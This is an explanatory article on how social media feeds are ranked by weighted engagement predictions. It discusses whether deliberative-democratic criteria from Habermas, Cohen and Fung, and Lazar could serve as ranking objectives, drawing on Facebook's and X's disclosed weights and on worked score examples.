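# Deliberative-democratic criteria as objectives for ranking social media and news feeds

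## How feeds are ranked and why democratic theory is brought in

Social media platforms and many news sites use recommender systems, software that selects and orders the items in each user's feed. Most large platforms order feeds by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, reshares and viewing time they expect an item to get from that user. Some political theorists and computer scientists want feeds to meet a different standard, taken from deliberative democracy. In that theory, collective decisions are legitimate when they rest on inclusive public discussion in which people exchange reasons. The standard includes a fair chance to be heard and exposure to competing views. Ranking systems work with numbers attached to posts, so applying the standard requires a number that represents it and a place in the system to use that number.

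### From a pool of posts to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified description of the basic design that most commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search called candidate generation narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to between a few hundred and a few thousand. A slower, more accurate model then scores each candidate for that user, and the highest-scoring items go to the top. Many systems finish by re-ranking the leading items in comparison with one another, so that five posts by the same author do not appear in a row.

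Platforms draw candidates from different sources. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes two in the public code for its For You feed: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from other accounts that a model matches to the user's past engagement. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that each request in the 2023 version of the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidates, about half from followed accounts. Candidate generation is a rough first stage, but no later step can bring back a post it leaves out.

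### The score

The middle of the process comes down to one formula. For a user *u* and an item *i*,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{a} w_a \times p_a(u,i)$$

Here *a* runs over the actions a user might take, such as liking, replying or resharing. $p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user *u* will take action *a* if the platform shows them item *i*. The weight $w_a$ sets how much that action counts. For each candidate item, the system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. It then sorts the candidates from the highest total to the lowest.

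The probabilities come from a model trained on past behaviour. Arvind Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, summarises the logic as predicting a user's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts. X's model predicts fifteen actions, including blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights and so lower a post's ranking. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Instagram some terms in the sum predict a quantity, such as seconds of viewing, rather than a probability, and that the deployed formula also multiplies some groups of terms together.

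As an invented example of what the weights do, suppose a like has weight 1, a report has weight −50, and the platform is choosing between weights of 10 and 2 for a reply.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if replies weigh 10 | Score if replies weigh 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Post B | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.024 | 0.000 |

Post B, which draws more argument, ranks above the other post under the first setting and below it under the second, although the predictions are the same in both columns. Li and Gao distinguish estimating how users will react, which is a forecasting task, from setting the worth of each reaction, which is a judgment by the platform. Engineers can check a forecast against what users went on to do, but they can't determine from behaviour logs how many likes a reply is worth.

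In practice, platforms set the ranking weights to serve commercial aims. Instagram's engineers adjust the weights using live experiments that track a few main metrics, and Chen and colleagues name sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of visits and retention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a large video platform, likewise reports that the platform's business goals determine the weights.

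### Engagement as a proxy

A company may want revenue, loyal users or even a better-informed public, but these goals don't determine what to show one person at one moment. Narayanan argues that engagement can, because every item shown produces a record of whether and how the user reacted. Platforms therefore use engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something they cannot measure directly. They could instead ask users after each post whether they were glad to have seen it, but Edelson and colleagues, in a comparison of feed algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute, know of no platform that does this.

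Proxies are common outside computing too. A canteen manager who wants to know whether the food is good might count the plates that come back empty. The count is easy to take and partly reflects how good the food is, but plates also come back empty when the helpings are small. As a measure of good food, the count therefore has only moderate construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. If the manager pays the cook according to the count, its validity will soon fall, because the easiest way to raise the number is to serve smaller helpings.

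Something similar happened at YouTube. By Narayanan's account, the site ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous. YouTube then switched to expected viewing time, a better but still imperfect proxy. Even an accurate prediction can reflect something other than the post. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking. Much of the predicted chance reflects the viewer's habit and would be there for any post.

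*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) approaches the problem with the tools psychologists use to measure concepts such as intelligence. Researchers in that field expect to argue over whether a test measures the concept it is named for. A measure is valid only for a particular concept, so likes may be a tolerable measure of enjoyment without measuring whether a user met an opposing argument or whether a speaker got a fair hearing.

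Platforms know that engagement has limits. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement" (quoted in *Recommended Selves*, 2026). Stray and colleagues list signals that some scores include alongside predicted reactions, such as the credibility of a source and whether an item tends to inspire people.

### Four places where another value can enter

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes three steps from a value to a changed feed in its case studies: people turn a desired outcome into a concept, turn the concept into a metric, and use the metric to adjust the recommendations. The last step can take different forms, because the metric can serve as a label that a model learns to predict, a weight in the score, a constraint on the set of items shown, or a measure for auditing the result afterwards.

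A model learns to predict the labels it is trained on. Narayanan reports that in early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to predict their answers, so that it could demote posts predicted to be bad. The first model suppressed objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Such labels are expensive because people have to judge many examples before a model can imitate their judgments. The labels also affect the feed only if the ranking uses the model's predictions, and Facebook still had to decide how much engagement to give up when using them.

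That decision is about weights. A platform can easily raise the weight on a reaction it already predicts or add a new term to the sum. At Instagram, according to Chen and colleagues, a new term is a configuration change that ships within hours and can be reverted as fast, whereas a new label means retraining a model. But Li and Gao point out that a weighted sum makes every predicted action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate, so enough predicted likes can always make up for a shortage of replies. They tested this in a simulation built on X's published code and calibrated with posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and in some settings increased it. Scaling down the scores of posts whose predicted replies and quotes fell below a threshold did reduce it. The result comes from simulated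 users and one way of rating sources, but the same exchangeability applies to any value added as a term in a weighted sum.

Constraints apply to the feed as a whole. X's model scores each candidate post independently, which keeps the scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. But scores assigned this way can't reflect whether the top ten posts all make the same point, so the system has to impose variety after scoring. X does this for authors by lowering the scores of posts from repeated authors. A rule about viewpoints could work at the same stage, but re-ranking can only rearrange posts that candidate generation has already found.

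Some values fit none of these places and can be used only in an audit. For example, how evenly a platform spreads attention among millions of speakers depends on all its feeds over weeks or months, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a score for one post. Ordinary testing is of little help. Platforms test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, which works only if each person's behaviour is independent of the others'. Narayanan observes that collective harms break this assumption, because if a feed damages public debate, the damage also reaches the comparison group. An audit measure is less likely than the others to become misleading in the way the empty-plate count did, as long as nobody is trying to raise it.

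### Why no ordering is neutral

A platform that declines to pick a value still has to choose what to show, because people post far more than anyone can read. Instagram estimated that by 2016, before it introduced algorithmic ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes feeds as systems that allocate attention, filling a small number of slots from a much larger supply. Any rule for filling the slots gives them to some speakers and not others, and people who want an audience learn what the rule favours.

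Critics of engagement ranking often propose a return to the reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. This is also a ranking rule, with time of posting as the score, and it favours people who post often and those who post when their followers are awake. Narayanan adds that such feeds still have rich-get-richer effects, in which accounts with large audiences gain even larger ones. There are still good reasons to like the rule, since users can understand it, they choose whom to follow, and the platform doesn't guess what will hold their attention. But these are reasons to prefer one distribution of attention to another, which is the kind of choice the platform hoped to avoid.

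The same difficulty affects the word "amplification", the extra distribution a platform gives an item, because claims about it mean little until someone names the baseline. In an essay on communicative justice for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar considers comparing a post's reach with that of the average post, with what it would have reached under a different rule, or with what it would have reached on a private server with no platform. He compares a platform to a noticeboard outside a village shop, which gives every notice a larger audience merely by being there.

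A platform could accept that it has to choose how to rank its feed without adopting deliberative standards. It could instead choose what each user would want on reflection, or what is most profitable. But it could not treat the present arrangement as the absence of a choice. A list of harms to avoid is not enough to guide that choice. Stray and colleagues note that a rule against promoting false information gives a news recommender no guidance on which true information to select, and Lazar argues that platforms need a positive ideal for the same reason.

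### The public sphere and deliberative democracy

The ideal that writers on feeds draw on most often comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. His 1962 book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, traces the history of the public sphere, the open and informal space in which citizens form opinions on matters of common concern, from the salons of eighteenth-century Europe to the mass media of the twentieth century. Medieval rulers had displayed their power before a public that had no part in the discussion. In the salons and the early press, the better argument was supposed to count for more than the speaker's rank. Habermas thought that large organisations later undid much of this through advertising and public relations, so that public life again became a stage for prestige. Fuchs (2026), in *Reason and Communication*, explains that Habermas called this reversal "refeudalisation".

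The most common criticism of the book is that it idealises a world that shut out women and workers. Fuchs considers this a misreading. He argues that Habermas was holding societies to their own promises, and that Habermas himself said unequal access to education and property had undermined those promises from the start. If the public sphere is a standard that was never fully met, the failures of real debates do not refute it, and engineers cannot reproduce it by copying an earlier medium.

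In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas turned the history into a theory of democracy with two tracks. Parliaments and courts make binding decisions under fixed procedures. People notice, name and argue about problems in a looser surrounding network of media, associations and everyday conversation. This network supplies parliaments and courts with issues and reasons but has no power to decide anything. In his account, elections are necessary for a law to be fully legitimate, but the discussion behind the law must also have been open to those it affects.

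Feeds belong to the informal track, and much of its discussion now takes place on them. Narayanan notes that platforms apply the same optimisation to entertainment, health information and political speech, so a formula that may suit dance videos also determines which arguments about a tax reach which voters. Lazar doubts that anyone can separate a political part of the public sphere from the rest, since people end up discussing politics in every medium they have. The two-track theory narrows what one can ask of a ranking system. Nobody scrolling through a feed has to reach a decision, so a feed does not fail merely because its users still disagree. The remaining demands concern how opinion forms: who gets heard, what information reaches people, and whether they come across reasons other than their own.

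## What the deliberative criteria require

*Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation of the Political Public Sphere* (Habermas, 2022) sets out two conditions that can make a majority decision acceptable even to people who voted against it. The first is inclusion, meaning that everyone the decision may affect has an equal right to take part. The second is deliberation before the vote, in which participants discuss the relevant topics, information and proposals as fully as they can, with arguments for and against. Without the shared religion that rulers in earlier societies could use to justify their power, a society has only its procedure to justify decisions. In Habermas's view, people will accept the results only if the procedure includes them and tends to produce good answers.

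### Inclusion and the filter of reasons

A process can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. A panel of epidemiologists may weigh the evidence on school closures carefully while excluding nearly all the parents. A snap referendum includes the parents but does no filtering. Similarly, a feed-ranking rule that promotes carefully argued posts strengthens the filter, but if people with more schooling write most of those posts, it also narrows the range of people who get an audience.

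Habermas expects less of the public sphere than of a legislature. He argues that only state institutions, above all legislatures, can meet both conditions even approximately, because they have procedures designed to do so. Public discussion only has to produce competing opinions that are well enough informed for people to vote on rational grounds.

Habermas doesn't expect the public to agree. "To argue is to contradict," he writes, and because consensus is out of reach, he judges public discussion by the quality of the contributions. People who care whether they are right argue harder, and he welcomes this because they can only learn of their mistakes from others who are free to disagree. He presupposes agreement only on the principles of the constitution, which give a losing minority a reason to accept the result for the time being. So a platform that counted how often its users ended up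 agreeing would be measuring something his theory doesn't require, and one that hid arguments to avoid conflict would be working against the theory.

Habermas says he takes this standard from what citizens already assume when they take part in democracy, not from some "far-fetched ideal" of his own. This is his reply to the common complaint that no real public comes close to meeting it. Voters, for example, assume that all votes count equally and that there will be a fair chance to revise a bad decision. People act on these assumptions even though reality often falls short of them, and Habermas thinks a democracy is in danger when its institutions openly fail to meet them for years. He doubts that Donald Trump could have roused the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 if political elites had not disappointed many citizens' expectations in this way for decades.

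On this view, deliberation is a precondition of democracy, so a society needs enough of it rather than as much as possible. Nothing in the essay implies that a feed containing twice as many reasons is twice as democratic. A minimum level of deliberation that the ranking must meet would fit the argument better than a term in the score that the system maximises.

Habermas writes that deliberative quality is hard to turn into data even for a single committee or court, and harder still for a national public, so he falls back on figures for media use. In Germany the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60% in 2005 to 22% in 2020, which he reads as a sign that people now take in political news less thoroughly. He calls his inferences educated conjectures. The label is fair, because time spent with a newspaper is an imperfect proxy for informed opinion, just as viewing time is an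 imperfect proxy for a video's quality.

Habermas writes almost nothing about ranking in the essay. He describes platforms for much of it as blank slates whose owners neither edit nor select content. He concedes only near the end that this picture is naive, or at least incomplete, for companies such as Facebook and YouTube, whose algorithms steer what people see. He wants platforms to be liable for false content, as newspapers are, and calls it a "constitutional imperative" to maintain media that keep public discussion inclusive and deliberative, but he doesn't explain how a feed should order posts to achieve this.

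### Five conditions and three norms

In their 2021 chapter *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, the political theorists Cohen and Fung divide the ideal into eight criteria that can be examined separately. Five are conditions, meaning rights and opportunities that give each person an equal and substantive freedom to communicate. The other three are norms that many participants must hold for the public sphere to work democratically. The first two columns below give the criteria and their definitions, and the other columns explain what the definitions imply for anyone who wants to test the criteria.

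| Criterion | What it requires | Who can claim it | Opportunity or outcome | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Basic liberties, including expression and association, with a strong presumption against restricting speech for its viewpoint | Every person, chiefly against the state | Opportunity, protected by law | Whether laws and penalties fall harder on some viewpoints |
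| Expression | Good and equal chances to express views on public issues to a public audience | Every person, as a speaker | Opportunity | Whether speakers who make similar efforts are equally likely to reach people outside their own circle |
| Access | Good and equal access to instructive information on public matters from reliable sources | Every person, as a reader or viewer | Opportunity | Whether people can find such information with reasonable effort, and who cannot |
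| Diversity | Good and equal chances to hear a wide range of views on public issues | Every person, as a reader or viewer | Opportunity | Which views lie within easy reach of each person, whether or not they click |
| Communicative power | Good and equal chances to explore interests and ideas with others, so as to reach common understandings and advance common concerns | Every person, together with others | Opportunity | Whether people who share a problem find one another, keep talking and get others to take it up |
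| Truth | Not misrepresenting one's beliefs, not being reckless about the facts, and correcting errors | Participants, from one another | Conduct | What speakers believed, and what they did when someone showed them to be wrong |
| Common good | Concern for the common good, on some reasonable view of it that treats others as equals | Participants, from one another | Disposition | Why people take the positions they take |
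| Civility | Readiness to justify one's political positions to others in terms of the common good, and to listen to them | Participants, from one another | Conduct | Whether people give reasons when challenged and respond to the reasons of others |

All five conditions concern opportunities, but a platform's logs record outcomes. A speaker with ten readers may have had the same chance as one with ten thousand and simply posted less, or written about something few people care about. Working back from the outcome to the chance means comparing speakers who are alike in other ways. For the expression condition, let *R* be the number of strangers a person reaches in a month, *e* a reasonable level of effort, and *g* and *g′* any two groups of speakers. One way to make the condition testable is to require

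$$P(R \ge k \mid e, g) = P(R \ge k \mid e, g') \ge q$$

The criterion requires that speakers who make the same effort have the same probability of reaching at least *k* strangers, whichever group they belong to, and that this probability be at least *q*. The equal probability represents "equal" in Cohen and Fung's definition, and the floor *q* represents "good". Both parts are necessary. Without the floor, a platform that showed nobody's posts to anyone would meet the criterion. The theory doesn't specify *k*, *q* or the groups to compare, so whoever builds the measure has to choose them.

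Suppose 1,000 landlords and 1,000 tenants open accounts to write about rent control. After a month, 400 of the landlords have reached at least 100 strangers, but only 200 of the tenants have. Suppose also that 750 of the landlords posted daily but only 250 of the tenants did, and that in both groups half of the daily posters and a tenth of the others reached that many strangers. Landlords and tenants who posted equally often had the same chance of reaching them, so the whole gap comes from how often people posted. The platform might therefore not be at fault. But if the tenants posted less because they work two jobs, or gave up when nobody answered, then comparing only people who posted equally often hides the inequality that the condition is about.

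Another problem is that Cohen and Fung use their list to judge two whole systems, the mass media of the twentieth century and the digital public sphere of the twenty-first, rather than single platforms. Someone who sees only one side of an argument on Instagram may get the other from television, so a company can't tell from its own logs whether that person had good chances to hear both.

The norms are harder to observe, because they concern what people believe and intend. Two people can post the same false sentence about a vaccine, one lying and the other repeating what a doctor told them. A fact-checker would label both posts the same way, but only the liar has broken the norm of truth. The duty to follow the norms also falls on the participants, not on the company. In *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere*, Cohen and Fung (2023) argue that the democratic potential of the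 digital public sphere will remain unrealised unless participants take more responsibility for how discussion goes there, although they also list public regulation and good design among the things it depends on.

The criteria also compete because a feed has few slots. Giving slots to unknown speakers, for the sake of expression, leaves fewer for reliable sources of information. Diversity and communicative power can also conflict. People with a rare disease, or workers in a dispute with one employer, need to spend time talking among themselves before they can make their case to others, but their feeds would score low on a measure of viewpoint diversity.

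### Whether speakers are entitled to an audience

Cohen and Fung argue that people are entitled to a fair opportunity for expression, but that this "is not a right to have others listen". On this view, someone whose post is shown to a thousand people has no complaint if they all scroll past it.

In his essay on communicative justice, Seth Lazar thinks speakers have a stronger claim. He divides communication into expression and attention. Posting now takes almost no effort, so attention is the scarce part. Lazar argues that when a central authority such as a platform distributes a scarce good among moral equals, each of them has a right to a just share. He adds that being heard is a way of being acknowledged as a member of the moral community, and that people whom everyone ignores feel like outcasts from it. He also gives a political reason, which is that people have a claim to take part in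 what he calls civic publics, the groups that form to hold a powerful body to account, and they can't do so if the other members never see what they write.

The right Lazar defends is modest. It covers only a first hearing by some appropriate audience, and speakers can forfeit it by what they go on to say. Lazar also accepts that a platform can show people a post but cannot make them pay attention to it. In feed design, the two positions therefore differ less than they first seem to, since both require the platform to give speakers a fair chance of display. Lazar's view adds a minimum for each individual. Under Cohen and Fung's condition, a platform could give every speaker the same nine-in-ten chance of an audience, and the speakers who got no audience would have no claim against it. Under Lazar's argument they would have a claim, and proposals to guarantee every speaker a minimum number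 of impressions need an argument like his.

Above the floor, Lazar applies fair equality of opportunity, a principle the philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs and public offices. Under this principle, not everyone wants a given post, and talent and effort should influence who gets it, but nobody should lose the chance because of morally irrelevant facts about them, especially facts that reflect past injustice. Lazar therefore objects to feeds that direct more attention to people who already have a lot of it, and to what he describes as worrying tendencies to favour white men.

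For audiences, Lazar draws on another of Rawls's ideas, that inequalities should benefit the worst off. A platform should first serve people's interests in accurate beliefs, common action and entertainment as well as it can. Lazar then gives special weight to marginalised groups, whose members should not get worse service because of their position in society. He does so partly as redress and partly because communication otherwise tends to compound disadvantage. He says he cannot defend this principle at length, and he declines to rank it against the claims of speakers. Rawls put equal opportunity first, whereas Lazar would consider accepting less of it among speakers if audiences gained a great deal. That may be sensible, but an engineer would still not know how much equal opportunity among speakers to give up for a given gain to audiences.

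The comparison with jobs is weakest on talent. A hospital can define a good surgeon before it looks at the applicants. On a platform that ranks by engagement, a talent for attracting attention is partly whatever the formula rewards, so people who are good at provoking others would seem to have earned the audience the formula gave them. Fair opportunity for speakers therefore needs a standard for what deserves attention that doesn't depend on the formula.

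### Reasoned argument, or toleration and trust

One of Cohen and Fung's norms, that people should defend their views in terms of the common good, could supply part of that account. They propose encouraging this norm rather than enforcing it as a rule. Lazar would still drop it, because people can excel at this kind of argument through rhetorical skill and superficial cleverness, without being reasonable or public-spirited. He also expects privileged people to find the norm easier to meet than those who want to overturn that privilege.

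Lazar thinks civic publics can do without good argument. A group that wants to hold power to account has to stay together through its disagreements. For that, its members need enough toleration to talk and listen to one another, and enough trust to commit to a decision procedure before they know who will win.

Dahlberg (2007) had already raised the worry about privilege in *Rethinking the fragmentation of the cyberpublic*, objecting that deliberative democrats overlook the inequalities of power through which people deliberate and reach consensus. The part about consensus does not apply to Habermas (2022), who expects none in public debate, but the part about deliberation still applies, because inequalities in who sounds credible can be just as large when a debate ends in open disagreement.

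Cohen and Fung can reasonably answer that civility in their sense is a readiness to give reasons and hear them, which has little to do with good manners. An angry post by a tenant facing eviction can meet this standard even when the landlord's polite but evasive reply does not. They could add that powerful people can often get their way without giving reasons, so a norm that obliges them to explain themselves mostly helps everyone else. Lazar's own view seems to need some norm of this kind, because the members of a civic public may tolerate and trust one another and still be wrong about the body they are criticising. Lazar's insistence on reliable information partly addresses this problem, but people also have to weigh that information, and they do so largely by arguing.

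His objection becomes stronger once a platform builds the norm into a ranking system. A citizen who breaks the norm risks only the disapproval of others. But a model that scores comments for reasons and respect will score writers higher when it recognises their style, so a habit that Cohen and Fung wished to encourage becomes a condition of reaching an audience. Toleration and trust would be no easier to rank by, because they are attitudes people have towards each other, usually studied through surveys, and not properties of a single post. Lazar calls promoting them "a subtle art" and suspects that indirect methods may work best. A platform could more easily survey its users about trust after changing the feed than include trust in the ranking score.

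### Whether social media has a settled democratic role

All these criteria presuppose that social media is a place for deliberation. Patberg (2025), in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, criticises reformers for redesigning platforms before deciding what they are for. He describes five democratic uses of platforms. People can get political information, deliberate, organise protest, or express approval through a kind of informal vote, and governments can mine the data to learn what citizens want.

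These uses call for different designs. A state-funded platform might suit deliberation because it would not depend on advertising, but it might be a bad place to organise against the state. Patberg warns against deducing the role of social media directly from a theory of democracy. Dommett and Verovsek had argued for something close to that in a 2021 article, which proposed that policymakers draw on deliberative theory for a positive vision instead of reacting to each new problem.

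Patberg's own answer also draws on Habermas's view that parliaments mostly follow their own routines, and that citizens can determine the direction of decisions only when a problem attracts unusual public attention. Patberg believes that citizens now struggle to create such moments even in major crises, and cites the inertia over climate change. He concludes that regulation should first of all strengthen people's power to interrupt the routine. As evidence that users expect this of platforms, he cites the reaction to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, but he quotes three published commentaries, which are weak evidence of what many citizens think.

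Patberg's warning matters when a single criterion is the ranking objective. Hashtag campaigns such as #MeToo rely on large numbers of short, similar posts, which a feed that rewarded reasoned exchange might rank low. Cohen and Fung's list is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes communicative power, which covers much of what Patberg wants to protect. Platforms also cannot wait until the question of their role is settled, because the current ranking already favours some of the five uses over others. Patberg accepts that some harms, such as disinformation that incites violence, can be addressed without a theory of social media's role.

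### Whether the problem is political

A different objection is that bad actors, not platforms, undermine democracy, as Chambers (2024) argues in *Wrecking the public sphere*. According to Patberg's summary, her earlier response to Habermas attributed the fragmentation of the public sphere to the polarising strategies of certain politicians and concluded that regulation would struggle to reverse it. She still gives platforms some blame, writing that their algorithms systematically fail to rank truth higher. If she is right about the main cause, a better feed would address only its effects.

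Some evidence supports her view. *Epistemic Crisis* reports that American political media have a fairly insular right wing, anchored by Fox News and Breitbart, while the rest of the system is more varied and closely interconnected. Left and right use the same technology, so if technology alone produced echo chambers, one would expect to find them on both sides. Davis describes a growing consensus among researchers in the early 2020s that the role of platforms in creating echo chambers had been greatly exaggerated. Bruns (2026), in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation*, argues that worries about echo chambers and filter bubbles focus on the wrong problem.

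Habermas partly agrees. He writes that digital media may make a "limited contribution" to decline alongside other causes, and he lists background conditions that no platform controls, including a liberal political culture and enough social equality for people to take part.

The American comparison shows that technology alone is not enough to produce the pattern. Ranking may still have an effect, because the same rule can work differently on two parties with different leaders and news outlets. Politicians also learn what a feed rewards, so a polarising strategy may be partly a response to the ranking. Lycarião distinguishes fragmentation from the mere growth of media choice, and notes that research on fragmentation often confuses it with echo chambers and political polarisation. Evidence against echo chambers therefore does not necessarily show that the public sphere is not fragmented.

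Lazar avoids most of this by separating the cause of a problem from the means of improving it. He argues that even if users are to blame, platforms still decide how attention flows, much as governments have to protect people from threats that governments did not create. Several of the criteria don't depend on what caused the problem. A speaker whom the ranking passes over for no good reason has been treated unfairly, whether or not the ranking has made anybody more hostile. Chambers's argument applies to the narrower hope that changing a feed will mend a divided country. It also gives a reason not to judge a deliberative criterion by polarisation alone, because politics outside the platform could swamp any effect of the feed.

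### Who may set the target

Even a well-chosen ranking objective could be set by someone who has no right to set it. Lazar imagines an AI system that governs all public communication, serves everyone's interests and distributes the benefits fairly. He thinks we should still ask what entitles it to govern. The same question applies to any company that decides on its own what a healthy public debate looks like and ranks billions of posts accordingly.

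Lazar finds users' agreement to a company's terms an inadequate justification. People who reject a dominant network lose access to their audience and gain no other forum, so consent given under these conditions is of poor quality. A feed also affects people who never joined, and nobody can consent on their behalf. He also thinks communities should shape the terms of their common life, which millions of separate clicks on "accept" don't achieve.

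Democratic governments have a better claim to run feeds, but Lazar doesn't want them to do it either. States have strong motives to silence critics, and powers created by a democratic government may later serve an authoritarian one. Platforms also cross borders, so European rules can change what people see in countries that had no say in them. Letting users vote on policy might help, but he fears the votes would be for show, with the company still controlling the agenda. Lazar thinks Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has made some good judgments, but Meta decides what the board may consider and how to carry out its rulings.

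He prefers a division of labour. Elected governments would give platforms a broad mandate and hold them to it, but stay out of daily operations. He takes this to be roughly the intent of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Independent public bodies modelled on the BBC or private companies with different incentives could carry out the mandate. Until something like this exists, he allows companies that sincerely pursue communicative justice a provisional authority, because they are competent and no one else is better placed.

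Turning these criteria into operations involves many moral choices. Even if a legislature required fair chances for all speakers, engineers would still decide how many strangers make up an audience, which groups to compare and how low to set the minimum. Lazar's rules of procedure partly address this problem. He wants platforms to state their design choices in advance, along with the alternatives they could have adopted, and to give outsiders enough data to check the effects across the whole system. These rules would let other people see which values the engineers had chosen and argue for different ones, though they would not give the engineers a democratic mandate.

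## Ranking by engagement at Facebook and X

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the engagement weights at Facebook and X, because a former employee leaked Facebook's and X has published its own. The ranking score multiplies each predicted reaction by its weight, so the weights show which reactions each company wanted more of. Researchers have also compared the feed X's weights produce with what users say they want.

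### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that prompted conversation among friends and family over videos and articles that people watched or read passively. The company called this objective "meaningful social interactions". Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported the points it assigned to each interaction in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, using internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment or a message 30 points. Facebook adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

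An objective that gives a comment 30 times the weight of a like rewards posts for drawing comments, including comments from people the posts infuriate. Hagey and Horwitz report that European political parties complained to Facebook that the change pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. The figure deserves some caution, because parties have reasons to blame a platform for their own conduct.

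Facebook later changed some of the weights. According to Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus in *The Washington Post* (2021), each emoji reaction, including the angry face, at first counted as five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity on the site did not fall.

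By its own account, Meta, Facebook's parent company, still ranks the feed by such predictions, which it now draws from thousands of signals.

### X's published weights

Twitter, which became X later that year, released its ranking code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, Arvind Narayanan considered the engagement formula the most important disclosure and the first of its kind by a major platform. The company had to publish the formula's weights in a separate file because engineers adjust them too often to keep them in the code. At first a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply,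 half its original value.

X published a much fuller version on 13 August 2026, including the weights it was using. In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, Antipov (2026) lists a weight of 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply or a quotation. X has kept updating the code since. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, a user's commentary on a release from after 24 November 2026, gives newer values for several of the same actions.

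| Predicted action | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

Soon after the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take the action, and on average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. A weight therefore reflects both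 how much X values an action and how rare that action is, so readers cannot infer the company's values from the weights alone.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions. It also describes adjustments that X makes after the sum. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow. Another step makes very similar posts less likely to appear together. X also raises the weight on a predicted reply to an original post from 5 to 20 when the reader and the author follow each other.

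X's formula now also counts viewing time. The 2023 version appeared to ignore how long people paused over a tweet, which pleased Narayanan because he expected such a term to promote posts that people can't help staring at. In the August 2026 code, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading.

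X may also have begun to ignore some engagement. Mick describes labels for posts that appear to fish for replies, shares or clicks, and X says that predicted replies "are not counted" for a post with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one of its switches is missing from the public code. If the rule is in force, X has had to judge the post's content to keep its count of predicted replies meaningful.

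Publishing the code allows only limited scrutiny. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that outsiders could read the formula but could not run the trained models, which the company withheld to protect users' privacy. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers a later version less transparent than it looks because a large learned model now selects the posts. Readers of the code can see how much weight a reply carries, but not which posts the model predicts people will reply to.

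### Two posts and one changed weight

Suppose two posts about a city's housing budget could appear in a user's feed. Post A explains where the money goes, and Post B accuses the other party's voters of wanting to ruin the city. The probabilities below are invented. The weights are X's from August 2026, except that the last column uses the later weight for "not interested".

| | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score at −43.2 | Score at −55.72 |
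|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Post B | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0022 | 0.085 | 0.057 |

For Post B in August, the calculation is

$$0.5(0.040) + 1(0.010) + 5(0.030) - 43.2(0.0022) = 0.085$$

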